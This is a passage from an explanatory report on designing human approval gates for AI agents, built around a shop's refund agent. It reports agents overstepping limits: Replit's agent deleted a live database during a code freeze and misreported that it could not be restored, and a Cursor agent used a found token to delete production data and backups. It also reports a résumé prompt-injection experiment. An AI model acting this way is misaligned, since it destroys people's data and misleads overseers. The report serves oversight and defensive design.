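| Read the customer's record | Allow | Forbid reading other customers' records |
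| Read the order | Allow | Forbid reading other customers' orders |
| Check the delivery status | Allow | None |
| Read the refund policy | Allow | None |
| Pay the refund | Notify | Require approval for large refunds; forbid refunding more than the customer paid |
| Update the customer's record | Notify | Require approval to change an address or bank details; forbid deletion |
| Email the customer | Allow | Require approval if the text departs from the shop's template; forbid sending to an address not on the record |

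In an ordinary hour, the agent would make 600 calls without telling anyone and 200 with a notification. No call would wait for approval unless an exception applied. The shop could group the notifications into an hourly summary, since few people would read 200 separate messages.

### A rule for setting the threshold

The table doesn't specify how large a "large" refund is. One way to decide is to compare the loss that a review would prevent with what the review costs. The shop should require approval when

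p × q × L > c + d

where:

- *p* is the chance that the proposed action is harmful
- *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is harmful
- *L* is the loss that nobody can recover if a harmful action goes ahead
- *c* is the cost of the review
- *d* is the cost of the delay.

Without a review, the shop loses *pL* on average. With one, it loses *L* only when the reviewer misses a harmful action, an average of *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, but pays *c* + *d* every time. The review therefore prevents an average loss of *pqL* and is worthwhile when *pqL* exceeds *c* + *d*.

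Suppose that 1% of proposed refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones, and delay costs nothing. A review takes 90 seconds at $30 an hour, so it costs $0.75. Reviewing a $60 refund would prevent an average loss of 0.01 × 0.7 × $60 = $0.42, which is less than the review costs, so the refund should go through without one. Reviewing a $2,000 refund would prevent an average loss of $14, so that refund should wait. Review breaks even for a refund of $0.75 ÷ 0.007, or about $107.

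This threshold applies to the money the shop can't recover, which may be less than the refund. If the shop usually recovers half of any mistaken payment, it should start reviewing refunds at about $214. If each delay for review costs the shop $0.50 in goodwill, the loss threshold rises to about $179.

The rule leaves out the cost of refusing valid refunds. If reviewers refuse 1% of them and each refusal costs the shop $20 in goodwill, a review costs about $0.20 more and the break-even loss rises to about $135.

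### Where the rule fails

The biggest problem is that the shop doesn't know *p*. If *p* is 1%, a $60 refund should go through, but if it's 2%, the refund should wait. Suppose the shop audits 300 refunds and finds three mistakes. The 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the right threshold could be anywhere from about $37 to more than $500.

Software can try to estimate *p* for each action. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) tested a system that does this for small language models, using signals such as the model's confidence in its output and whether repeated attempts agree. The system passes doubtful steps to a stronger model and requires more confidence before an action that changes or destroys something. Across 52 tasks, the small model took eight risky wrong actions alone and two with the system. Those numbers are small, and a stronger model did the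 checking rather than a person. The signals are also better suited to detecting when a model is confused than when a customer is lying, because a convincing lie in a ticket can make the model very confident in issuing a refund it should have refused.

Customers can also change *p* by responding to the threshold. If fraudsters learn that the shop doesn't review refunds under $107, they will ask for $100. Reviewing a random sample of smaller refunds would make this less attractive.

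Errors are also often correlated. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the errors are independent, the shop can expect about one mistake an hour and will rarely see more than five. Suppose instead that the agent works perfectly for 99 hours, then misreads a policy change and gets every refund wrong for an hour. The average error rate is still 1%, but the bad hour costs $6,000. If the fault starts overnight and nobody notices for eight hours, it costs $48,000.

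When an agent's errors are correlated, some reviews are more valuable than the rule implies, because catching one mistake can prevent the next hundred. Reviewing five refunds an hour would cost $3.75. If all the refunds are wrong and the reviewer has an independent 70% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all five is about 0.2%. But the reviewer's mistakes may be correlated too. If the misread policy makes every refund look reasonable, the reviewer may approve all five.

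Rare, large losses are even harder to handle. Ordinary mistakes cost the shop an average of $0.60 per run, or 1% of $60. If one run in a million also leaks the customer database, at a cost of $600,000, that adds another $0.60 per run. Half the expected loss then comes from a leak that happens about once every 14 months. A shop that has gone six months without a leak might assume the chance of one is zero. It might also go bankrupt before it has done enough runs for its losses to average out. For losses like this, it's better to make the action impossible than to estimate *p*, for example by giving the agent a credential that can't export customer records.

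### Limits on totals

A threshold for single refunds does not limit the total. If a faulty agent paid a $100 refund every second, it would pay out $360,000 in an hour without any refund reaching $107. So the shop also needs a cumulative limit. Huang and Zhou include rate limits and budget caps in a pattern they call "Blast Radius Control", which is partly meant for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together.

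The refund agent normally pays out $6,000 an hour, so the shop might set an hourly limit of $9,000. The faulty agent would reach this in 90 seconds, and its software could then hold every further refund for approval. But an hourly limit won't catch an agent that pays the usual amount to the wrong people. Limits for each order and each customer can catch some of these cases. For example, four $60 refunds on one $60 order would each fall below the $107 threshold, but a limit equal to the order's price would block all but the first.

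A cumulative limit must also work when an agent makes several calls at the same time. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. It books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel, then cancels the hotel because the total is over budget. The flight is non-refundable, and the trip is cancelled. Each call could pass a budget check if the check didn't count the other booking. To prevent this, the software should reserve the cost of each call from the budget before sending it.

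Payments with an unknown outcome should count towards the limit too. If the refund agent pays $60, gets no reply and tries again, the customer may receive $120. An *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the payment processor recognise a repeated request, can prevent the second payment if the processor supports one.

Limits on totals work only for harms that add up in an obvious way. They are much less useful when several different actions combine to cause harm.

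### Why a call's name is a poor guide

The same tool or API endpoint (the address to which software sends a particular kind of request) can do something trivial or ruinous depending on its arguments. The refund agent could use "update_customer" to add a note or to replace a customer's bank details. "Send_email" might send a receipt to one person or a price list to everyone. Tiers should therefore not be assigned by name alone, with "get_order" always going through and "issue_refund" always waiting.

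Some tools accept almost any instruction. The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example tool called "execute_sql", which runs whatever database query the model writes. A permission that covers this tool by name allows a query that deletes all of yesterday's orders as well as one that counts them.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that simple labels work badly. The researchers wrote software to find destructive tools, which they defined as tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The software looked for verbs such as "delete" and "send" in tools' names, and also used their descriptions, annotations and confirmation code. In a sample of 40 code repositories, it read 188 tools that the researchers judged destructive, but flagged only 54 of them. In the wider study,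 the researchers examined 366 flagged tools and found that 97 were not destructive.

A better rule is based on the tool, its arguments and what has already happened. For a refund, the shop's software can check the amount, the order's price, any earlier refunds and whether the order belongs to the customer who wrote in, all before it sends the call. Free-text arguments are harder to check, so it's safer to replace a tool like "execute_sql" with several tools that each do one thing.

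The type of an action on a website doesn't always show whether it can be undone. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise agents, has developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is "always", scrolling is "never", and clicking a button is "maybe". The system uses a language model to decide whether the "maybe" actions need a person's approval.

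### MCP's safety annotations

The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach *annotations* to its tools, including some that describe how risky each tool is. A tool with `readOnlyHint` set to true is supposed to change nothing. For a tool that does make changes, `destructiveHint` indicates whether they may be destructive or are only additions. Two other hints indicate whether a call is safe to repeat and whether the tool interacts with the outside world.

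If a server provides no annotations (hints about how a tool behaves), the agent's software should assume that the tool can change things, may be destructive, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside systems. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project described these defaults in a March post. The obvious use for annotations is to let read-only tools run freely and ask for confirmation before destructive ones.

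However, the server's developer writes the annotations, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A malicious server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. The specification therefore requires software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* advises programmers never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

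If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, it still seems reasonable for the shop to be more careful with that tool, since it loses little by doing so. The danger is in relaxing a check because of an annotation. The shop could rely on annotations from a server that its own staff wrote and control, but the project reports that most software treats any server the user has installed as trusted.

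An annotation can be misleading even when the developer is honest. A refund adds a transaction and an email adds a message, so a developer could mark both tools as non-destructive. Yao and colleagues would count both as destructive, because one moves money and the other sends a message. Annotations also describe a tool rather than a particular call, so a $60 refund and a $2,000 refund made with the same tool have the same annotation. The group that maintains the annotations is considering whether software should evaluate some of them when a tool is called.

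Many servers provide little useful information about their tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools, and every server in the sample annotated either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov found `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of the 98,291 tools they surveyed, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 3.1% of all the tools surveyed were labeled as destructive.

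Most software that runs agents ignores the hint too. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits, and in 39 of them `destructiveHint` did not affect whether the software asked for approval. They then paired a sample of destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if the applications asked for approval for every tool that lacked a "read-only" or "non-destructive" label.

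Users would also get many more unnecessary requests. For tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. This could cause *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that follows many mostly harmless requests.

Younesi recommends combining the hints with a local list of permitted actions. The shop can write its own list for the refund agent, since there are only eight calls to classify. It should review the list whenever a supplier adds a tool or changes what an existing one does.

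## How does an approval gate work?

Suppose the shop holds every refund above $107 for approval, and a customer writes at 5 pm to say that her $2,000 sofa never arrived. The courier has marked the delivery as lost. The refund agent's model outputs a call to "issue_refund" with the order number and the amount. An approval gate would handle the call like this:

1. **Intercept the call.** The harness sends the call to the gate instead of the payment processor, so no money moves yet.
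2. **Test it against policy.** The gate first applies rules that no approver can waive, such as the ban on refunding more than the customer paid. This refund passes, but it is above the threshold, so it needs a person.
3. **Save the run.** The gate stores the conversation, the results of earlier calls and the pending call. The software can then shut down and pick up the same run later.
4. **Notify an approver.** The request goes to someone with authority over refunds of this size. The shop's settings determine who that is, not the agent.
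5. **Show the call and its effect.** The approver sees the order number, the amount and the card that will receive the money. She also sees the expected change (the total refunded on this order will go from $0 to $2,000), the customer's message and the courier's status.
6. **Record the decision.** The gate stores who decided, when, why and on exactly which call.
7. **Send the call.** If the approver agreed, the gate attaches the shop's credential and sends the request to the processor.
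8. **Return the outcome.** The model receives the processor's result or the refusal, and the run continues.

The wording of a refusal matters because it becomes part of the model's input. If the model receives only the word "error", it might propose two refunds of $1,000 instead. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its Agents SDK (a kit for building agents), explains how developers can write the refusal text themselves. In the sofa example, a developer could use that text to tell the model not to propose another refund and to let the customer know that an employee will reply.

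LangChain, which makes the LangGraph agent framework, warns developers about a related mistake. Its software lets a reviewer reject a call or "respond" in the tool's place, and the model receives a response as a successful result. If a reviewer used "respond" to turn down the sofa refund, the agent could then email the customer that her money was on its way.

The email could also go out too early if the model requests the refund and the email in the same turn. In LangChain's per-call mode, calls that don't need approval run immediately while the others wait. The shop should therefore make its email tool reject any message about a refund that the processor hasn't confirmed.

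### Tying an approval to one action

An approval gives little protection if the software can use it for a different action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a security design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Each approval expires and applies only to a particular *hash* of the tool and its arguments, which is a short fingerprint computed from that data. The same data always produces the same hash, and any change almost certainly produces a different one. A gate that follows this design would compute the hash again just before sending the sofa refund. If the amount had changed to $20,000, the hashes wouldn't match and the gate wouldn't send the call.

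A hash protects only the data that goes into it. If the call contains an order number and the software looks up the customer's card later, someone could change the card without changing the hash. The shop should look up the card first and include it in the hashed data. The software must also write the arguments in a fixed order, or two identical refunds could have different hashes. Since anyone can compute a hash, the gate has to keep its approvals somewhere the agent can't write to, or sign them with a key the agent doesn't have.

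The gate needs one time limit on how long a request can wait for an answer and another on how long an approval remains valid. A request might reasonably wait overnight, but 15 minutes is plenty of time to send a refund after approval.

Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise the agent could send the same $2,000 refund twice, and the hash would match both times. In a single step, the gate has to check that an approval is unused and mark it as used. If these were separate steps, two copies of the software could both find the approval unused and both pay the refund.

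LangChain's documentation describes one way an approved action can run twice. If a reviewer's software submits several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the other answers can run even though their requests still appear as pending. If the reviewer then answers those requests again, the tools run a second time.

### Retrying without paying twice

Suppose the gate marks the approval as used and sends the refund request, but the connection drops before the processor replies. The gate can retry safely with the idempotency key described earlier, if the processor supports one. It should create the key once, save it with the approval and send it with every attempt, because a new key could cause a second refund. Since processors may delete old keys after about a day, a gate that retries later should first check whether the refund exists.

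Pausing a run can make an agent repeat actions. When a LangGraph run resumes, it restarts the current step from the beginning, not from the line where it paused. If that step added a "refund requested" note to the customer's record before pausing, resuming would add a second one. LangChain advises developers to put such changes after the pause or make them safe to repeat. Retrying a step could also pay a refund twice if the step failed after paying it but before finishing.

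### Checking the facts again

Suppose the courier finds the sofa and delivers it at 8 the next morning, and the approver approves the refund at 9. The refund is wrong even though the hash matches and the approval is recent and unused.

After a long pause, LangChain recommends rechecking outside facts such as prices, stock and policies before making a change. The gate could save the facts behind the request (the courier's status, the amount already refunded and the version of the refund policy) and compare them with the current values just before sending it. If the status has changed from "lost" to "delivered", the request should go back to the approver.

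However, rechecking whether a call needs approval can undo a rejection. LangChain lets developers write a rule for which calls need approval, and the software runs the rule again when the agent resumes. If the call no longer needs approval, the software ignores the reviewer's decision and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, the shop might require approval only once the day's refunds exceed a limit. If a reviewer rejected the sofa refund at 9 the next morning, the refund would still go out because the daily total had reset at midnight. The shop should evaluate the rule once and save the result.

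### When nobody answers

If the sofa request arrives at 2 am, there may be no one to answer it. The usual default is to *fail closed*, which means the action doesn't happen unless someone approves it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this for cybersecurity agents when a review times out or becomes unavailable, and Singapore's framework for agents gives similar advice more generally.

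The shop still has to decide what the agent tells the customer. Holding the money until morning is safe, but if the agent told her that she isn't entitled to a refund, it would be giving her a decision that nobody at the shop has made. It could instead tell her that an employee will look at her request.

If an agent proposes freezing an account while a thief is emptying it, waiting for approval could be much worse than freezing it by mistake. So the default while a request awaits approval should depend on the action, and someone has to choose it beforehand.

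An approval gate also needs a way to handle requests when the first approver is away. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its cloud platform, includes sample code that sends a reminder about an expense claim after four hours and escalates the claim to a manager after 24.

The same guide shows how easy it is to get the default wrong. Its timeout example checks whether an approval came back before continuing, but its basic example, which waits up to seven days, doesn't. If a timeout returns an empty result, as the timeout example implies, code copied from the basic example would process the expense after seven days without a response. Developers should test for this by letting a request expire and confirming that nothing happens.

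### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a gate

The simplest way to ask for approval is to write "never issue a refund above $107 without permission" in the agent's prompt. This makes an unapproved refund less likely, but nothing stops the refund if the model outputs the call anyway.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and hosting software. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, although he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, which limits what an agent can reach, whatever its instructions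 are.

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates a similar case to 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with the hosting provider Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to his account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request to Railway's API. This deleted the live database and its backups.

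Crane created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could delete data. Railway confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that the token gave access to everything in the account, and concedes that its design didn't make the choice of access level obvious. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that the latest backup PocketOS could restore was months old. But Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

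The agent did have written rules, including one that prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent later produced a statement that it had violated its rules, which the press called a confession. This is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model's explanation of its actions can be plausible without being accurate. The git rule also may not have covered a request to Railway's API. A prompt can always leave gaps like this, and even a perfectly worded rule would not have blocked the request.

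The problem persists in newer models. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

### Where to enforce the gate

A gate can sit in the agent's framework, in a separate gateway or in the third-party service. The table includes the prompt for comparison.

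| Place | What blocks an unapproved call | How a call could get through | What information is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | The model outputs the call | The conversation |
| Agent framework | The code that runs the agent's tools | The agent uses an ungated tool or finds another credential | The whole run |
| Gateway | A separate program that alone holds the credentials | Someone leaves a credential elsewhere, or the gateway's rules are wrong | The call and any context the framework sends |
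| Third-party service | The service's own software | The service has no suitable rule | The request and the account, but not the ticket |

A gate in the framework is the easiest to build and can show the approver the most. It may be enough for the refund agent, which can make only eight kinds of call. It is much weaker for a coding agent that can run arbitrary commands and read files on the same computer. The PocketOS agent made its request directly with a token it found on the computer, so a gate around an official "delete volume" tool would not have caught the request.

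A gateway keeps the credentials away from the agent. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent has no network connection to the systems it manages. Every action has to pass through the gateway to separate tool servers, which hold the credentials. The gateway checks arguments as well as tool names, so it can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running but forbid it to reduce the number to zero. When a call needs approval, the gateway shows a human reviewer the requester's identity, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change.

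The design also enforces some of the same rules inside Kubernetes, so if an agent gets around the gateway with a stolen token, Kubernetes still rejects a change those rules forbid. The rules are in both places because the gateway has more context but Kubernetes is harder to bypass. This leaves more rules to keep consistent, and the gateway is an attractive target because it holds every key. Podala Narasimha argues for the design by reasoning and hasn't measured how well it works.

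Third-party services can protect their customers regardless of which software makes the request. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway let people undo a volume deletion for 48 hours if they made it on the website, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same 48-hour period for the API. Unlike with an approval gate, the deletion goes ahead unless someone cancels it. The delay helps only if somebody notices in time, which is likely when a company's whole database disappears but less likely for an old archive.

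The shop could combine these approaches. A gateway would hold the only key that can issue refunds, and the payment processor would reject any refund larger than the original payment. The processor would have no record that the courier had found the sofa, so the gateway would still have to check for that. The shop would also have to search its other computers for old keys, since the agent could use any copy within its reach to bypass the gateway.

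### How three products pause an agent

OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangGraph and Cloudflare Agents can all pause a call until a person approves it, but they leave different parts of the work to the developer.

| Product | What pauses | How long it can wait | What the approver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The run, at the end of the model's turn | As long as the developer stores the run | In OpenAI's example, the agent's name, the tool and its arguments |
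| LangGraph | The workflow, at a point the developer chooses | Indefinitely | Whatever the developer sends; the ready-made approval component supplies the tool and its arguments |
| Cloudflare Agents, Workflow approval | A task or tool operation | Months or years, unless the developer sets a timeout | Whatever the developer displays; the example shows an amount, a description and the requester |
| Cloudflare Agents, Code Mode | A program the model has written, before it makes a call | Until an expiry the developer sets | The pending operation and its arguments |

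Cloudflare also lets MCP servers ask people for input, and it expects them to answer within minutes. This works much better for a user at a screen than for the shop's overnight queue.

In OpenAI's SDK, an approval request reaches the main run even if it came from an agent working under another agent. The application saves the run as text and can load it again days later. OpenAI warns developers not to put secrets in this text unless they mean to store them. It also advises recording which version of the software created the text, since the agent's code may change while the request is pending. The text should be stored where the agent can't edit it, or the agent could change the call after the approver has seen it.

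The SDK lets an approver allow all later calls to the same tool in a run, which is unsuitable for refunds. If she did this when approving a $150 refund, a $2,000 refund later in the run would go through without another request. The SDK can also combine several mouse and keyboard actions into one approval request, so the approval screen needs to show all of them.

Developers also have to be careful with sample code. In one of OpenAI's examples, the program prints "Approval required" and then immediately approves the call itself. This is a reasonable way to demonstrate the SDK, but a company that copied it would have an approval gate with no human reviewer.

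LangGraph's ready-made component lets a reviewer approve, reject or edit a call. For example, the reviewer could reduce the sofa refund from $2,000 to $1,800. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a large change can lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool again. When several calls need approval, the component matches the reviewer's answers to them by order by default, so a mix-up could approve the wrong refund. A newer option, which LangChain recommends for new agents, is safer because it matches each answer to a call by the call's identifier.

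In Code Mode, which Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* labels experimental, the model writes a short program that makes several calls. When the program reaches a call that needs approval, Cloudflare's software records the call and stops the program. After approval, it runs the program again from the start, but uses the saved results of earlier calls instead of repeating them. *How Code Mode works* explains that the run ends with an error if any call has different arguments the second time, which has much the same effect as checking a hash. A late approval can't restart a run that has finished or that someone has rejected.

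Rejecting a call in Code Mode does not undo the calls before it. Developers can write a function that reverses a particular action, and the software can run these functions in reverse order. Any action without such a function stays in effect. If the program had already marked the customer's record "refunded" when the approver rejected the refund, the shop would need to correct the record separately.

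The audit table in Cloudflare's sample code records the decision, the person, the time and any reason given, but not the arguments. In a dispute over the sofa, the shop could prove that someone approved workflow 417, but perhaps not that the person saw the $2,000 figure. The shop should store the arguments or their hash with the decision.

### Drafts, dry runs and second approvers

Some services let an agent prepare a change without carrying it out. The agent can then do most of its work unattended, and a person can review the result when convenient. An email service might let an agent save a draft for an employee to send. Similarly, Railway's *staged changes* collect proposed changes to a project and show the differences, and nothing takes effect until someone deploys them.

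Podala Narasimha suggests offering a "propose" version of every tool that changes something. An agent that manages servers could open a *pull request*, a proposed change to files that a colleague reviews and merges. The agent needs no approval to open one because the review comes afterwards. This protection disappears if the agent's credential also lets it merge the change or, with a tool that drafts messages, send the draft.

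A *dry run* calculates what an action would do without doing it. It can reveal effects that are hard to see in the action's arguments. For example, a command to delete inactive customers might look harmless until a dry run lists 40,000 of them. The list can go out of date, so the software should generate it again and compare the two before deleting anyone.

For the most damaging actions, one approver may not be enough. Many business bank accounts can require a second person to approve large payments, and GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, can require several reviewers to approve a change before anyone merges it. If the service itself enforces the rule, an agent with a valid key can't complete the action alone.

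A company can also build two-person approval itself, as Cloudflare's guide shows. The sample code rejects a second approval from the same user, but it accepts whatever user identity the caller supplies, and its button for ordinary approvals always sends the name "admin". The application needs to take the identity from the approver's login instead. Otherwise one person, or an agent that can call the approval function, could approve the same payment twice under two names.

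## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

People often approve actions they should refuse. In two experiments from 2026 that mixed unwanted actions with ordinary ones, reviewers approved between a quarter and two-thirds of the unwanted ones, depending on how the software presented them. The rule for holding refunds was based on reviewers catching 70% of wrong refunds, which now looks a little optimistic. If they catch 45%, a review that costs $0.75 breaks even on a refund of about $167 instead of $107.

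### How often a person is involved

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use has the broadest data on whether anyone is there to catch a mistake. The company had Claude classify each of 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls from its public API. It also studied sessions in Claude Code, where it could follow a run from start to finish.

In the API sample, 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible.

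The refund agent differs from most of this sample because one in eight of its calls sends an email, which can't be undone. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls. Agents that repeatedly edit files make many calls, so they are heavily represented when the sample is drawn by call. Even so, 0.8% of the sampled calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible actions.

People were less involved in complex tasks. Claude found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It also suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

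These figures describe one company's customers, and a model, Claude, produced the labels. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not check them against the underlying data. Claude judged each API call in isolation, so it could miss a human reviewer who didn't appear in the text it saw, or a harmful series of calls that each looked ordinary. Even a correct "human in the loop" label doesn't show whether that human ever refused a harmful action.

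### What a 93% approval rate can hide

Claude Code's users approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of approval fatigue. The approval rate alone can't show that users are careless, because that also depends on how many of the proposed actions were harmful and how many of the harmful ones users refused.

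Imagine four reviewers who each receive 1,000 refund requests and approve 930 of them:

| Reviewer | Wrong refunds among the 1,000 | Wrong refunds refused | Valid refunds refused | Share of wrong refunds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 60 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 0 | 70 | 0% |
| C | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| D | 100 | 7 | 63 | 7% |

All four reviewers approve 93% of requests. Reviewer A stops every wrong refund, while reviewer B stops none and refuses 70 valid ones. Refusing requests at random could produce the same result as reviewer D.

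If only 1% of requests are wrong, as in the earlier example, a 93% approval rate means too many refusals. Programmers also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as preferring a different way to do the job.

A company's logs record which requests its reviewers approved, but usually not which ones were harmful. Researchers can solve this by planting harmful requests themselves.

### Experiments with planted actions

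In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 unpaid volunteers reviewed the actions of an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions. Six of the actions broke a restriction the user had set at the start. For example, an agent told to send an auditor only summary totals might ask to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

The researchers tested four versions of the approval request, with 20 people using each:

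| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restrictions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

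Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers hadn't published their analysis plan in advance, and they showed only correct consequence statements, which software in real use can't guarantee.

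Half of the actions in this experiment were unsafe. A refund reviewer who sees one wrong request in a hundred has less reason to be suspicious and might well catch a smaller share of the wrong requests.

Better requests can also lead reviewers to refuse more valid actions. If the experiment's rates held for 1,000 refunds, ten of them wrong, reviewers with the short description would catch four or five of the wrong refunds and refuse about 80 valid ones. With the consequence display, they would catch seven or eight and refuse about 140. If each wrongful refusal costs the shop $20 in goodwill, each additional catch costs nearly $400, which is worth paying to stop a $2,000 refund but not a $60 one. This estimate is rough because the difference in safe approvals was only seven decisions out of 120.

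In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks.

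People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven harmful ones. A second group saw only ten requests, because a model had screened out eight harmless actions, and blocked 53.9% of the harmful ones. Another group wrote standing rules for what the agent could spend, send, delete or read, and blocked about 40%.

Standing rules did poorly even though people wrote the rules themselves. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Most of the unwanted actions therefore came back to them as requests, and they approved 66.8% of those. People who were asked to approve every action let through only 40.3% of the unwanted ones. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

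The seven actions may also not all have been harmful. One was an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many travellers would be glad of such a call, and 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed it, whereas only seven let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. Without the call, this group's blocking rate rises to about 68%.

Reviewers disagree about risk in other settings too. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 actions by coding agents as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The shop can't count its reviewers' mistakes until it has a refund policy precise enough to show which decisions are wrong.

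People seem to notice much less when their job is to finish a task with the agent's help. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one of the nine scenarios, a hidden note in a résumé made a hiring agent favour that candidate. This is a *prompt injection*, text that someone puts in material an agent reads to redirect what the agent does. Across the scenarios, 8.6% of participants noticed something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

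The participants weren't acting as reviewers, so this doesn't measure how often approvers catch harmful actions. But an approver who relies on the agent's summary of a ticket is in a similar position. If text in the ticket has misled the agent, the summary will probably mislead the approver too.

### Confident reviewers and hidden mistakes

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 programmers work with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

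When the programmers missed it, they usually didn't suspect anything. In 34 of 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. This fits older research on automation bias, which Dissanayake and colleagues note depends on trust, workload and how reliable the machine has been.

A better display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new way to show the steps an agent had taken. Participants found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. So the shop shouldn't judge its approval screen by whether reviewers say they like it or feel confident using it.

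Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with agents. In the programming study, Python beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is a reason to choose refund approvers who know the returns policy and the usual frauds, even if they have never used an agent.

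### Does attention decline with practice?

The best field evidence on approval fatigue comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten submissions. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest tenth.

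In the same projects, approval of human-written code declined over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' submissions weren't getting shorter either.

The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the seven months, so approving more code may have been the right response to better code. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the change better because reviewers also commented less. But better code also needs fewer comments, so this evidence doesn't settle the question. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also reports signs of habituation in reviewers' behavior, but it did not find the expected deterioration in the language of their reviews.

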